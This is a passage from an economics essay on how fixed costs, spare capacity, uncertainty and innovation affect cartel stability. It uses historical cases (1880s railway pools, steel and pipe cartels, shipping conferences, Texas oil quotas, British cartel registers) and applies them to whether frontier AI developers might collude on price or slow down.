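Three firms running at full capacity sell 60 units at $40, which is nearly as profitable as colluding, so they have little to lose if collusion breaks down. Five firms have enough capacity to drive the price to zero, and a breakdown would cost each of them most of its profit. Beyond six firms, the price after a breakdown can't fall further, and each new member makes everyone's share smaller. At an interest rate of 50%, four to seven firms could hold the monopoly price, but three could not.

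The working-paper version, *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (1981), adds a fixed cost of entry and uses the example of doctors to illustrate how a lower fixed cost can lead to higher prices. The fixed cost of opening a practice is lower in Los Angeles than in Chicago, where it includes putting up with the weather. More doctors therefore settle in Los Angeles, where they have more idle hours. They all know that a price war would be terrible, so nobody starts one, and fees are higher than in Chicago. Brock and Scheinkman conclude that subsidizing entry never helps in their model, but they warn that the model leaves out too much to justify restricting entry.

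Idle capacity therefore gives a firm a reason to cut its price, as it did on Hadley's railways, but it also lets rivals respond with deeper cuts. A glut of AI chips could start a price war or deter developers from starting one.

Unequal capacity more clearly makes collusion harder. The largest firm has the most to gain from undercutting the others, and they have too little capacity to retaliate much. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if one of two firms has twice the capacity of the other, and the smaller one can't serve the market alone, the critical discount factor (the minimum weight firms must put on future profits to sustain collusion) is 0.67. With three times the capacity, it is 0.75.

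Firms could also collude by building less, which is closer to what people mean by a slowdown in AI. Ivaldi and colleagues think this is harder than colluding on price. Firms add capacity in large steps, sometimes years apart, so retaliation is slow. When demand is growing, each firm wants to build first, because a rival that sees a large new plant has less reason to add its own. It is also hard to punish a firm once its plant is finished, since rivals can only adapt to it. Ivaldi and colleagues cite work by Kai-Uwe Kühn showing that firms cannot collude on capacity at all if demand never changes and plants never wear out. Growth and depreciation both make collusion easier, because firms then have to keep building and can retaliate with their next plant. Kühn was studying paper mills, which wear out more slowly than chips, so this obstacle should be smaller in AI.

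### Cheating that rivals can't see

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. In a simple version of the problem from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms each see only their own sales, and in some periods customers buy nothing. A firm that has sold nothing can't tell whether demand collapsed or its rival secretly undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had collapsed, its rival could keep undercutting it without being punished.

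Firms can solve this by starting a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, then returning to the high price after a fixed number of periods. The price war has to last long enough to deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.8, two periods are enough if demand fails one time in ten, but firms need five if it fails three times in ten. If demand fails more than three times in eight, no price war is long enough and collusion breaks down.

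In this model nobody cheats, but price wars still happen because firms have to respond to bad luck as they would to cheating. A price war is therefore poor evidence that a cartel has ended. Porter tested the idea on an American railway cartel of the 1880s. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a secret price cut is a private discount to a large business customer.

Fixed costs cancel out of the decision whether to cheat, but they matter more than the earlier algebra suggests because firms have to survive the price wars. In the example, each developer would lose $10 billion for every year of a price war. A company that may run out of money before the price recovers has little reason to care about later profits, so its discount factor is low. A heavily indebted firm could badly want a truce and still need cash too urgently to keep it. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*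 (Dal Bó, 2002) adds that collusive prices depend on both the level of the discount factor and how much it varies.

### Why a boom can break a cartel

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high, although economists used to associate price wars with recessions. A firm that cheats during a boom takes its rivals' customers when there are unusually many to take, and is punished later, when demand will probably be back to normal.

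Suppose two firms split a monopoly profit of 150 in a boom and 50 in a slump, and booms and slumps are equally likely each year. A firm that cheats in a boom gains an extra 75, then loses an average of 50 a year as punishment. To sustain the monopoly price, the firms therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 if demand were steady. If their discount factor is 0.55, they can still collude, but to make cheating unprofitable they have to cut the price in a boom until each earns about 39 instead of 75.

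In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can see what demand is, so the cartel lowers its price in advance to keep members from cheating and never has to punish anyone. These cuts only look like a price war. In Green and Porter's model, firms start a price war after a slump because they can't tell what caused it.

The evidence for price wars in booms is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner say their theory fits the railways of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and the price of cement. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. But it found that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect.

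The main problem with applying the argument that booms tempt cartel members to cheat to industries with high fixed costs is that their plants are often full in a boom, so a cheater has nothing extra to sell. The working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) covers a similar case, in which steeply rising costs stop a cheater from meeting all the demand. If the cartel holds its price steady in that case, a rise in demand weakens the temptation to cheat. Anthropic was in a similar position in the summer of 2026, when it was short of chips. The original argument would apply again if firms had spare capacity in a boom.

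Unlike a boom, steady growth makes collusion easier, because future profits are larger than today's. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if demand doubles every year, the critical discount factor (the lowest at which two firms can sustain collusion) falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This holds only if growth doesn't attract new competitors, but it usually does.

### Why fast innovation weakens collusion

Fear of a future price war restrains a firm only if it expects to be in the market when the war comes. Suppose that each year there is some chance that one of two firms will make a discovery that drives the other out of business. The winner would then have the market to itself and the loser would have nothing, whether the firms had kept colluding or one had cheated.

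If the yearly chance of such a discovery is 25%, Ivaldi and colleagues' formula gives a critical discount factor of 0.67. The factor rises to 0.83 at 40%, and collusion becomes impossible at 50%. These results are the same if the discovery comes from an outsider that replaces both firms.

Fast growth can offset this effect. If the chance of a decisive discovery is 40% and the market also doubles every year, the two formulas together give a critical discount factor of about 0.42, which is lower than in a market with neither innovation nor growth. Innovation alone therefore doesn't rule out price collusion among AI developers.

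New AI models also rarely drive rivals out of business. A temporary lead has a weaker effect, similar to that of a cost advantage. Suppose customers will pay up to $10, one firm's marginal cost is $2 and the other's is $4. If they split the market at $10, the lower-cost firm earns $8 on each unit it sells. In a price war it can charge just under $4, take every customer and still earn almost $2 a unit. Because the war hurts it less than it would if costs were equal, its critical discount factor is 0.67 instead of 0.5. A developer with the best model is in a similar position, and a cartel would have to give it a larger share of the market to keep it from cheating. If the lead keeps changing, the firms have to keep renegotiating their shares.

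All of this concerns agreements on price in an industry that innovates. An agreement to innovate more slowly is harder still, and Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research "very unlikely". Rivals can't easily see what a laboratory is working on. Research projects have uncertain results, so a firm that suddenly pulls ahead may have cheated or been lucky. They also take a long time, so a cheater can get far ahead before anyone can respond. But this conclusion is about firms that merely watch each other. Developers that let outside inspectors monitor their training runs would remove part of the problem.

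### Can competition fail to settle at all?

A more radical theory holds that some industries need agreements because competition in them has no stable outcome. The economist Lester Telser developed it from a game theory concept called the core. An arrangement is in the core if no group of buyers and sellers could do better by leaving it and trading among themselves. If every possible arrangement would lead some group to leave, the core is empty.

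In one example, each taxi has two seats and costs $6 to run, however many passengers it carries. A driver who stays at home avoids that cost. Three passengers would each pay up to $10 for a ride. The best outcome is for two taxis to carry all three passengers. This costs $12, so a fare of $4 each would cover it.

But the driver with two passengers collects $8 and makes $2, while the driver with one passenger collects $4 and loses $2. The driver who is losing money offers one of the other's passengers a cheaper ride. The other driver now has one passenger and does the same. A full taxi is profitable at any fare above $3, so both drivers want to fill theirs. At $3, the driver with only one passenger loses money and goes home, leaving behind someone who would have paid $6. If the drivers agreed to charge $4 and pool their takings, everyone would get a ride and both drivers would break even.

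This argument differs from Hadley's, in which costs are sunk and the price can settle at a ruinous level. The taxi drivers' costs are avoidable, and the fare never settles. If both drivers had already paid their $6, they would compete for three passengers with four seats between them, and the fare would fall to zero.

*The Economic Problem of Fixed Costs and What Legal Research Can Contribute* (Bittlingmayer, 1989) argues that markets with substantial fixed costs generally have no competitive outcome. A ban on cartels may therefore do harm as well as good. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge and antitrust scholar, makes the milder claim that it can be efficient to divide an industry into many firms, which gives managers better incentives, and still have those firms coordinate.

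Bittlingmayer was partly replying to the legal scholar John Shepard Wiley, who had criticized both the theory and the evidence for it. The taxi example is indeed fragile. With 301 passengers and 151 taxis, a fare of $3.01 covers everyone's costs, and the one unpaired passenger hardly matters. Passengers could also book in advance, which would stop drivers from poaching them, or the last passenger could pay more for a private ride. An empty core is also hard to recognize from outside, because unstable prices could equally come from an ordinary cartel whose members cheat.

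AI developers sell tokens in any quantity to many customers, some of whom sign contracts in advance. The taxi drivers' problem is therefore probably small for them, and a weak excuse for fixing token prices.

### Staying out without an agreement

Firms sometimes hold back without any agreement or fear of punishment because they doubt they would recover a cost they haven't yet paid.

Suppose two companies have each built a powerful AI model and neither is selling access. To start selling, a company would have to spend $10 million on a web interface, help manuals and a team to monitor misuse. A company that sells alone makes $100 million before this cost. If both sell, competition pushes the price down to the cost of inference, and each loses its $10 million. Each company would most like to be the only seller, but would rather neither sold than both did.

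One stable outcome is that the first company sells and the second stays out, and another is the reverse. If neither knows which of them should go ahead, there is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each enters with the same probability, p. For a company to be willing to leave its decision to chance, entering must be worth exactly as much as staying out, which is zero. A company that enters finds itself alone with probability 1 – p, so

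(1 – p) × $100 million – $10 million = 0, which gives p = 0.9.

If the set-up cost is $80 million instead, p falls to 0.2.

| Set-up cost | Chance that each company enters | Both sell | Only one sells | Neither sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| $80 million | 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Each company makes zero profit on average in both cases. After a cartel collapses, firms with avoidable fixed costs could play this game every year, which is one way the punishment considered earlier could reduce their average profit to zero.

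High costs that companies haven't yet sunk can therefore produce restraint that looks like collusion. This restraint tends not to last, because if neither company enters this year, both can reconsider next year. With the $80 million cost and the same odds each year, the chance that nobody has entered after five years is about 11%. The example also assumes that the companies decide at the same moment. If one can move first, it enters and gets a monopoly while the other stays out.

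Real companies have further reasons to enter the market. They can often start with a rough version that costs much less. The first seller may also keep customers who never compare products, an advantage OpenAI had with ChatGPT. Most importantly, the example assumes that a second seller eliminates all profit. If two sellers could each still make $30 million, a $10 million set-up cost would deter neither, and even at $80 million each would enter with a probability of 0.29. A developer that expects margins like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 has much less reason to stay out.

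## What did railways, steelmakers, oil producers and shipping lines do?

The American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s ran a cartel and fought price wars, often within the same year. They had sunk large sums into track, and hauling one more wagon of corn cost little. If fixed costs drive firms into price wars, collusion or an alternation between the two, the history of these railways should show it. Steelmakers, pipe foundries, shipping lines and oil producers had some of the same costs but tried other ways of limiting competition.

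### The railways' cartel

The New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio railways founded a cartel they called the Joint Executive Committee. The committee set an official rate for grain and allotted each railway a share of the traffic leaving Chicago. It was legal until Congress banned such pools in 1887.

To police the shares, the railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who collected detailed figures on what each line shipped (Ellison, 2022, *Dynamic Competition*, MIT lecture). Counting was easy because each wagon had its owner's name painted on the side. The railways therefore knew how much their rivals carried, but not whether a rival had secretly charged a grain merchant less than the official rate.

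The railways also competed with Great Lakes ships, which were cheaper but slower. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) report in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* that grain took about three days to reach New York by rail and three weeks by lake and canal. Ice closed the water route every winter, so demand for the railways rose in late autumn and fell in spring.

Over the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886, the official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds, but it ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. At the start of the first price war, it fell from 35 cents to 16 in one week. Ellison points out that costs could not have fallen fast enough to halve the rate so suddenly, and he thinks the railways lost money when the rate reached 12 cents.

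In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter tested whether these collapses were changes in the railways' behaviour or just responses to demand and costs. He assumed that ice on the lakes changed demand for rail transport but not the cost of running a train, which helped him separate the effects of demand and cost. Using one pricing rule for cooperation and another for price wars fitted the weekly data far better than using a single rule throughout. On average, the railways charged about 28 cents when they cooperated and 16 cents when they didn't.

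Porter identified the price wars in two ways, from trade press reports and from a statistical model that estimated which weeks had price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh's yearly counts show that the two methods often give different results.

| Year | Weeks covered | Weeks of cooperation, from press reports | Weeks of cooperation, from Porter's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
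| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |

The model's version explains prices much better, though some of that is automatic because the model sorts the weeks partly by their prices. Mariuzzo and Walsh find that the model broadly matches an official report of 1893, which independently records when the cartel kept to the recommended rate.

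How close did the cartel come to a monopoly? Economists often answer with the formula

(price – marginal cost) / price = θ / ε.

Here ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. θ is 0 if the price equals marginal cost and 1 if the firms charge what a monopolist would.

Porter estimated that cooperation raised the price by about 72%, other things equal. If price wars pushed the price down to marginal cost, the margin under cooperation was 0.72/1.72, or 42% of the price. He estimated ε at about 0.8, so θ was about 0.42 × 0.8, or 0.34. Three firms in Cournot's model would have about the same θ without colluding.

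Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-estimated the model to allow for demand in one week resembling demand in the next. He got an ε of 1.8 and a slightly larger price gap, which put θ at about 0.85 and makes the same cartel look almost as effective as a monopoly. His ε is more believable, because with an ε below 1 the railways could have earned more simply by raising the rate.

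Ellison also estimated that a week of price war had about a 93% chance of being followed by another, so the average war lasted about 14 weeks. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, which could have been a sign of cheating. But this effect was too weak to deter cheating, because a railway that cheated might gain 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Ellison found signs that some railways did cut prices secretly. He found little sign that wars were more frequent in booms, although Rotemberg and Saloner had suggested they would be.

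Fink may have been too slow to punish cheats, or he may have watched for something that Ellison's data don't capture. There were only 8 to 11 price wars, too few to tell. Mariuzzo and Walsh think unexpected changes in the New York grain price set off the wars. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, find that the cartel also lowered its rate when new railways entered and when the lakes were about to open to shipping. A new line, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in mid-1883. By Porter's model, more than half of the weeks of price war came in 1884 and 1885.

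Fixed costs explain why these railways wanted a cartel and why rates could fall so far when it broke down, but not why it broke down when it did. The railways had the same track and the same debts in the week they charged 35 cents as in the week they charged 16. Something else had to trigger the breakdown, such as a new entrant, a shock to demand or a suspicion of cheating.

According to Bittlingmayer's *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (1984), pooling agreements stayed common despite the 1887 ban until the mid-1890s, when they faltered and many railways went bankrupt. The Supreme Court ruled against two railway agreements in 1897 and 1898, and railway mergers rose after each decision. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

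### Steel and the great merger wave

Manufacturers merged on an even larger scale. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 1,800 American firms disappeared into combinations with their competitors, and at least a third of these combinations controlled over 70% of their markets. In the standard account, *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895-1904*, Lamoreaux attributes the mergers to a sequence of events. Firms in several industries built expensive mass-production plants, many of them in a rush in the years before 1893. A financial panic and a depression followed. The owners of the new plants then competed for too few customers, and they merged to end the competition.

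The iron and steel industry is a useful test because its firms had very different costs. Lamoreaux compares these firms in *The Competitive Behavior of Small Versus Large Firms*. Small makers of pig iron and tin plate had little capital and relied on the reputation of their brands. When demand fell, weaker firms closed and others cut production. After the panic of 1893, the number of blast furnaces in use fell by as much as two-thirds. Ricardo expected this behaviour, whereas Hadley described furnace owners who had sold below cost for six years in the 1870s.

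Brands also protected prices. From January 1896 to July 1897, the price of ordinary tin plate fell by 17%, while the price of well-known brands in New York fell by only 4%. The owners of good brands gained when weaker rivals closed, so they had little interest in a cartel. When the chairman of a pig iron producers' association proposed a pool during the depression, only one major firm supported it.

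Large mills, by contrast, used more machinery and did more of the work themselves, such as making their own steel before rolling it into sheets. This turned costs that a small firm could avoid, such as buying sheets, into fixed costs. Large mills also sold standard goods that customers bought on price alone. When demand fell, they cut prices to keep busy, as Hadley's railways had.

In 1888, three makers of iron beams wrote to a trade bulletin that competition was keenest when the price covered materials and labour but only part of the overheads. They were defending their own collusion, so their letter alone is weak evidence. But Hadley had described the same incentive three years earlier, and had also concluded that firms had to limit competition or go bankrupt.

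Some industries limited price competition better than others. Steel rail makers had agreed on a price of $30 a ton in the early 1890s. After the panic of 1893 they lowered it in steps to $22, then raised it to $28 in 1895 and held it there for at least 16 months. Each change took effect within two months. Wire nail makers kept prices up for little more than a year before their pool collapsed in late 1896. Tin plate producers repeatedly tried to organize but failed.

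All three industries had heavy fixed costs, so those costs can't explain why only one of the pools lasted. Lamoreaux attributes the difference to spare capacity. The wire nail and tin plate industries had expanded unusually fast in the early 1890s, and many of their plants were running below capacity even before the depression. The owners were content to win customers gradually while prices were good, but they needed those customers immediately once falling demand turned profits into losses.

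In Brock and Scheinkman's model, spare capacity can strengthen a cartel by making retaliation a greater threat. In wire nails and tin plate, it weakened cartels instead. Brock and Scheinkman assumed that firms could wait for future profits, but new companies with interest to pay in a depression could not.

The nail makers merged next. In April 1898, fourteen mills formed the American Steel and Wire Company, and by 1900 it and its successor owned nearly every wire nail plant in the country. Most large tin plate producers also combined into one company in 1898. Both companies became part of United States Steel in 1901.

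Bittlingmayer argues instead that firms merged because the courts had begun to outlaw price-fixing but left mergers alone until 1904. The timing fits, since the number of manufacturing and mining firms that disappeared through mergers rose from 69 in 1897 to 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899, as the main decisions against cartels came out. *Iron Age*, the industry's trade paper, predicted in 1898 that one of these decisions would push manufacturers to merge.

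But the government brought only seven cases against agreements between competitors from 1895 to 1899, when hundreds of cartels existed. Britain had a smaller merger wave at about the same time, without a comparable law. And the wire nail pool collapsed some months before the first Supreme Court decision against a cartel, in March 1897. The law can't have caused that collapse, but it may well have led the nail makers to merge instead of trying another pool. Lamoreaux and Bittlingmayer largely explain different steps, the collapse of pools and the mergers that followed.

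In the nail and tin plate industries, fixed costs caused both the price war and the attempts to stop it, but only after overbuilding and a slump had left the plants with too little work. Lamoreaux stresses that such ruinous competition was the exception in the late 19th century.

Merging didn't bring lasting control either. Lamoreaux finds that most of the new combinations were less efficient than the rivals that appeared almost immediately, and soon lost their dominance. High prices and profits had made it profitable for new competitors to enter.

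### The pipe foundries' auction

The Addyston cartel is the best-documented attempt to justify collusion by pointing to fixed costs. Six foundries in Ohio, Kentucky, Alabama and Tennessee made cast-iron water and gas pipes for cities. When the government sued them, they admitted to having an association but said its purpose was to avoid great losses from "ruinous competition". The appeal court's 1898 opinion, *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co*, quotes their minutes and letters at length.

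The six foundries began in December 1894 by paying a bonus into a shared fund, usually $1 to $4 a ton, on pipe they sold in most southern and western states. They hoped this would discourage them from undercutting each other. They also reserved certain cities for each foundry. Prices rose in the reserved cities but not elsewhere, and by May 1895 the members had agreed to try a stronger arrangement.

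Under the new scheme, a committee fixed the price of each order before the customer saw any bids. The foundries then held a private auction. Whoever offered the group the largest bonus won the order, and the others protected the winner by bidding higher in public. In December 1895, for example, the committee fixed a price of $23.40 for a pipe order from Omaha, and the foundry at Bessemer, Alabama, won it with a bonus of $8.

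The association handled reserved cities in a similar way, but without the auction. In February 1896, St. Louis asked for bids on 2,800 tons. The association had reserved the city for the Bessemer foundry and fixed the price at $24 a ton, with a bonus of $6.50. The foundry's vice-president wrote to the other members that he would need two outside bidders. Two members then bid $24.37 and $24.57.

After paying the bonus, the Bessemer foundry kept $17.50 a ton. The court found that the Chattanooga foundry could have delivered the same pipe for $17 to $18 and still made a profit. So the winner received roughly what a competitive seller would have charged, and the members shared most of the overcharge. Members therefore had much less reason to cheat, since a foundry could earn money from an order without making the pipe. In January 1896 the Chattanooga company told its representative on the committee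 to stop bidding above a certain point, because it would make more money by letting the others take the work and collecting the bonus.

Freight costs did much to keep outsiders away. The six foundries could make 220,000 tons a year and other foundries in the same territory could make another 170,500 tons, according to CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co*, so the cartel had only a little over half of the capacity there. But pipe is heavy, and a distant competitor had to pay to ship it. Even so, when the member with rights to Atlanta asked for $24 a ton, a Philadelphia firm underbid it. The city rejected all the bids as too high, and the member won the second round by cutting its price by $1.25.

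Bittlingmayer defends cartels of this kind with a version of the empty-core argument. If competition among the foundries couldn't produce a stable price, an agreement may have been a cheaper remedy than a merger.

He also tries to make the argument testable. If fixed costs are the motive, firms should collude more when those costs are large and when a slump widens the gap between average and marginal cost, and they should collude even when entry is easy. Easy entry should discourage firms that only want monopoly profits. The pipe cartel fits the first two predictions, since the foundries had large fixed costs and organized during a depression. But a slump also makes monopoly profits more attractive, so the timing doesn't show which motive the foundries had.

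The price is better evidence. If $17 or $18 covered the full cost of pipe, including overheads, the foundries charged St. Louis at least a third more than they needed to survive, and Bittlingmayer's defence fails for that contract. But a manager with an idle foundry might call an order profitable if it covered iron, labour and a little more. In that case, $18 might not have kept the foundry open for long. In its letter, the Chattanooga company put its minimum prices between $13 and $14.75 a ton before freight, but it didn't say in that passage which costs it counted.

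Even on the generous reading, a foundry that needed to recover its overheads had no obvious need for fake bids. It could have refused to sell to the city below a certain price, as a firm with no agreement is free to do. The fake bids suggest that the members expected customers to refuse the price if those customers knew how it was set.

The court held that an agreement whose only purpose was to restrain competition and raise prices was void, whatever losses the members hoped to avoid, and it did not try to work out a reasonable price. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1899. That year the foundries became part of a single company, United States Cast Iron Pipe and Foundry, so the ruling ended the cartel without restoring competition between them.

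### Shipping lines and loyal customers

A shipping line that runs to a timetable has to sail even if the ship is half empty. Once it has announced the voyage, it owes the crew's wages and most of the coal bill, and carrying one more crate costs very little. A shipping line is less stuck with its ships than a railway is with its track, because it can move them to another route or sell them. But moving them doesn't help when every route has too many ships.

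From the 1870s, shipping lines serving the same route formed cartels called conferences, which agreed on freight rates and often on which line would sail when. Their main tool against outside competitors was the deferred rebate. A merchant who used only conference ships for six months earned back a share of the freight, typically 10%. The conference held this money for another six months and paid it only if the merchant had used only its ships for the whole year.

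Suppose a merchant pays £1,000 in freight every six months. By the end of the year, the conference is holding £200 of his money, £100 from each half. An outsider offers to carry one cargo that would normally cost £200. If the merchant accepts, he loses the £200 the conference is holding, so the outsider would have to carry the cargo for nothing to match the conference. A newcomer with a single ship can't offer regular sailings all year, so it can't easily ask merchants to leave the conference for good. Withholding the money made entry harder without requiring any member to lower its rates.

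Conferences also fought newcomers directly. In 1885 the Mogul Steamship Company, which the conference in the China tea trade had excluded, sent ships to load at the river port of Hankow. The conference lines sent their own ships to undercut it and withdrew rebates from merchants who had shipped with Mogul. Mogul sued, but the House of Lords ruled in December 1891 that the conference had done nothing unlawful.

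Fiona Scott Morton, in *Entry and Predation* (1997), studied entry into routes that British shipping cartels controlled between 1879 and 1929. The cartels admitted some entrants without a fight and started price wars against others. They were more likely to fight weak entrants, such as small or inexperienced lines with little money. This fits the idea that cartels accepted losses in a price war to drive out competitors that would run out of cash first. It fits less well with the idea that they cut rates only to fill empty ships, since a strong entrant takes just as much cargo.

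Such a war is a sign that a cartel is working. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) add that removing an outsider benefits a cartel by reducing competition and by making it easier for members to notice when one of them cheats. Their evidence comes from modern cartels that the European Commission prosecuted, but the same logic could apply to a shipping conference.

Fixed costs gave shipping lines a reason to cooperate, and members of the shipping conferences could use their greater financial resources to defend their agreements. The conferences lasted much longer than the American pools, largely because governments allowed them. The United States banned deferred rebates in 1916 but let conferences continue under supervision. The European Union withdrew the conferences' exemption from competition law only in 2008.

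### Oil and the shared reservoir

Oil producers in Texas and Oklahoma had the usual problem of sunk costs, since drilling a well was expensive and letting the oil flow cost very little. Unlike the railways, they could also lose their oil to a neighbour's well while they waited for a better price, because oil moves underground and American law gave it to whoever brought it to the surface.

Pumping fast also damaged the field. Pressure from gas and water pushes the oil towards the wells, and producers who used up that pressure too quickly left oil in the ground that nobody could recover cheaply.

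Suppose two landowners share a reservoir and oil always sells for $1 a barrel. If both pump slowly, they get 5 million barrels each. If only one pumps fast, that owner gets 6 million and the other gets 2 million. If both pump fast, they get 3 million each. Each owner does better by pumping fast, whatever the other does, so both pump fast and together get 4 million fewer barrels than if both had pumped slowly. They would have the same incentive to race even if wells were free.

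After the East Texas field was discovered in October 1930, thousands of small landowners and independent producers had a claim to its oil. By mid-1931, crude had fallen from around a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents. There were far too many producers for a private agreement on output. Regulators in Texas and Oklahoma had set production limits, but many owners ignored them or challenged them in court.

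In August 1931, the governors of Oklahoma and Texas sent troops to shut down wells. The courts rejected the Texas governor's use of martial law, and producers smuggled out large amounts of oil above their quotas, which became known as "hot oil". The quotas held only after Texas passed a law in 1932 that let its regulator match production to demand, and Congress banned the shipment of hot oil across state lines in 1935.

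These quotas protected the reservoir for everyone who owned part of it, and they also kept up the price, which benefited producers at their customers' expense. Officials could defend almost any limit as conservation. The rules also shifted some of the competition into drilling. Texas based quotas partly on the number of wells, so owners drilled many that the field didn't need, which added to the fixed costs of an industry that already had too much capacity.

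Texas kept limiting oil production until 1972, when demand had caught up and the regulator let wells run at full capacity. State inspectors and federal law helped these limits outlast every private cartel in American railways and steel.

The oil reservoir is the closest historical parallel to the fear that AI developers may move too fast for safety. In both cases, when one producer moves fast, the others bear part of the damage. But oil producers lost money from that damage themselves, and engineers could measure the falling pressure. AI developers bear some of the danger, but much of it falls on people outside the industry, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

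### How far can famous cases be trusted?

Firms in each of these industries had trouble holding back on their own, and the longest periods of restraint depended on checking or controlling what others did. Fink counted wagons, the foundries held auctions, the shipping lines kept their customers' money, and Texas sent inspectors. These measures made it harder to win business by undercutting, or less profitable to try, but they did not remove the fixed costs.

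These cases are well documented for reasons that could distort this picture. Porter could study the railways because the committee kept weekly figures to run its cartel. The pipe foundries' detailed minutes survive because the government sued the companies. Industries with equally high fixed costs that neither fought a price war nor formed a cartel left much less to write about. There may have been many of them, since Jones found that large manufacturers mostly avoided ruinous competition.

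Failed attempts are also easy to miss. Lamoreaux's comparison is useful because it includes the tin plate makers who couldn't organize and the pig iron producers who didn't want to, as well as the rail makers who succeeded. Someone who studied only the rail makers would conclude that heavy fixed costs lead to cartels, while someone who studied only the wire nail and tin plate mills would conclude that cartels can't survive such costs.

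AI's physical assets also lose their value much sooner than a railway's. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips remain useful for one to three years and thinks two-year-old chips would be almost worthless after a crash. That may be too pessimistic, given how much Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the summer of 2026, but it suggests that a failed developer's chips would threaten its rivals for a much shorter time than a failed railway's assets would.

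Companies in these industries fought and colluded over the price and quantity of grain transport, steel, pipe, cargo space and oil, all of which could be counted. None of the industries tried to agree on slower research.

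## Which industries collude, and over what?

In the mid-1950s, agreements between competitors restricted competition in nearly half of British manufacturing. They were legal, but no court would enforce them. A 1956 Act required firms to register these agreements, including informal understandings, and to abandon them unless they could convince a new court that the agreements did more good than harm. Nobody knew how strict the court would be, so most industries registered their agreements instead of hiding or dropping them. In 1959 the court struck down the first agreements it heard, and firms soon abandoned nearly all the others.

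The resulting register also shows which industries had no agreement, so it avoids much of the problem with famous cases. *In Which Industries is Collusion More Likely?* (Symeonidis, 2003) uses the register to compare industries with and without agreements.

### What did the British cartels have in common?

The working-paper version, Symeonidis (1999), covers 151 industries, 71 collusive and 80 competitive. Symeonidis counted an industry as collusive if products under serious restrictions, such as minimum prices, made up more than half of its sales. He counted it as competitive if restricted products made up less than a tenth, and left out the industries in between.

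| Type of industry | Number of industries | Number with a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising below 1% of sales | 111 | 62 |
| Advertising above 1% of sales | 40 | 9 |
| Research below 1% of sales | 119 | 59 |
| Research above 1% of sales | 32 | 12 |

These features overlap, so Symeonidis estimated a probit model, which relates the chance of a cartel to several features of an industry at once. Capital had the clearest effect. The typical plant in a collusive industry had about three times as much capital as one in a competitive industry. The coefficient on the logarithm of capital per plant was between 0.51 and 0.80, and was statistically significant at the 1% level in every version of the model. If an industry had a 50% chance of having a cartel, doubling its capital per plant and changing nothing else would raise that chance to between 64% and 71%, according to these estimates.

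Advertising made cartels less likely. The coefficient on research was usually negative too, but it ranged from –0.87 to slightly above zero and was significant in only some versions of the regression. Cartels were most likely in industries whose price-adjusted sales grew by 15% to 30% between 1954 and 1958, and less likely where sales stagnated or grew faster.

Symeonidis found that concentration had no clear effect on collusion once he controlled for capital. When he left capital out, concentrated industries looked much more prone to collusion, so capital may explain some of the effect usually attributed to concentration.

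Symeonidis thinks capital matters because it keeps newcomers out, as the theory of collusion suggests. But firms with expensive plants also have more to lose in a price war, as Hadley argued, and the British data can't separate the two explanations.

Other research disagrees about whether the link exists. Symeonidis cites a study of American export cartels that found one, and a 1974 study of prosecuted American cartels that found no link between collusion and the share of fixed costs in total costs. His own measure covers machinery and other plant equipment, so it only approximates fixed costs. Among industries that sold mainly to other businesses, he found that capital per plant still mattered but capital per worker had no clear effect.

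The register also contains little information on how far each cartel raised prices. When the British cartels ended, profit margins held up better in capital-heavy industries than in those that used little capital, so cartels may have been most common in the industries where they made the least difference.

### Where does AI fit?

Frontier AI needs a lot of capital and research. In British industry, high capital needs made cartels more likely, while heavy research may have made them less likely. Symeonidis estimates that an industry needed roughly two to four times as much capital per plant to cancel out the effect of being research-intensive. By that estimate, the effect of data centres' capital costs would easily outweigh the effect of AI's research intensity.

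But the comparison extrapolates too far from the data. Symeonidis called an industry research-intensive if it spent more than 1% of its sales on research. Anthropic spent more than a third of its revenue on research compute alone in the first half of 2026. AI is also growing much faster than the industries on the register did. No collusive industry in the sample grew by more than 59% over the four years, whereas Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold every year.

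Research may hinder collusion only when it leaves firms with products of very different quality, because they then find it harder to agree on shares. Symeonidis suggests that some research-intensive industries avoided this problem because firms with poor products could not survive in them. For example, the few makers of heavy electrical machinery fixed prices, and probably all of them had large research budgets. The leading frontier AI models are also close in quality, but their ranking changes every few months.

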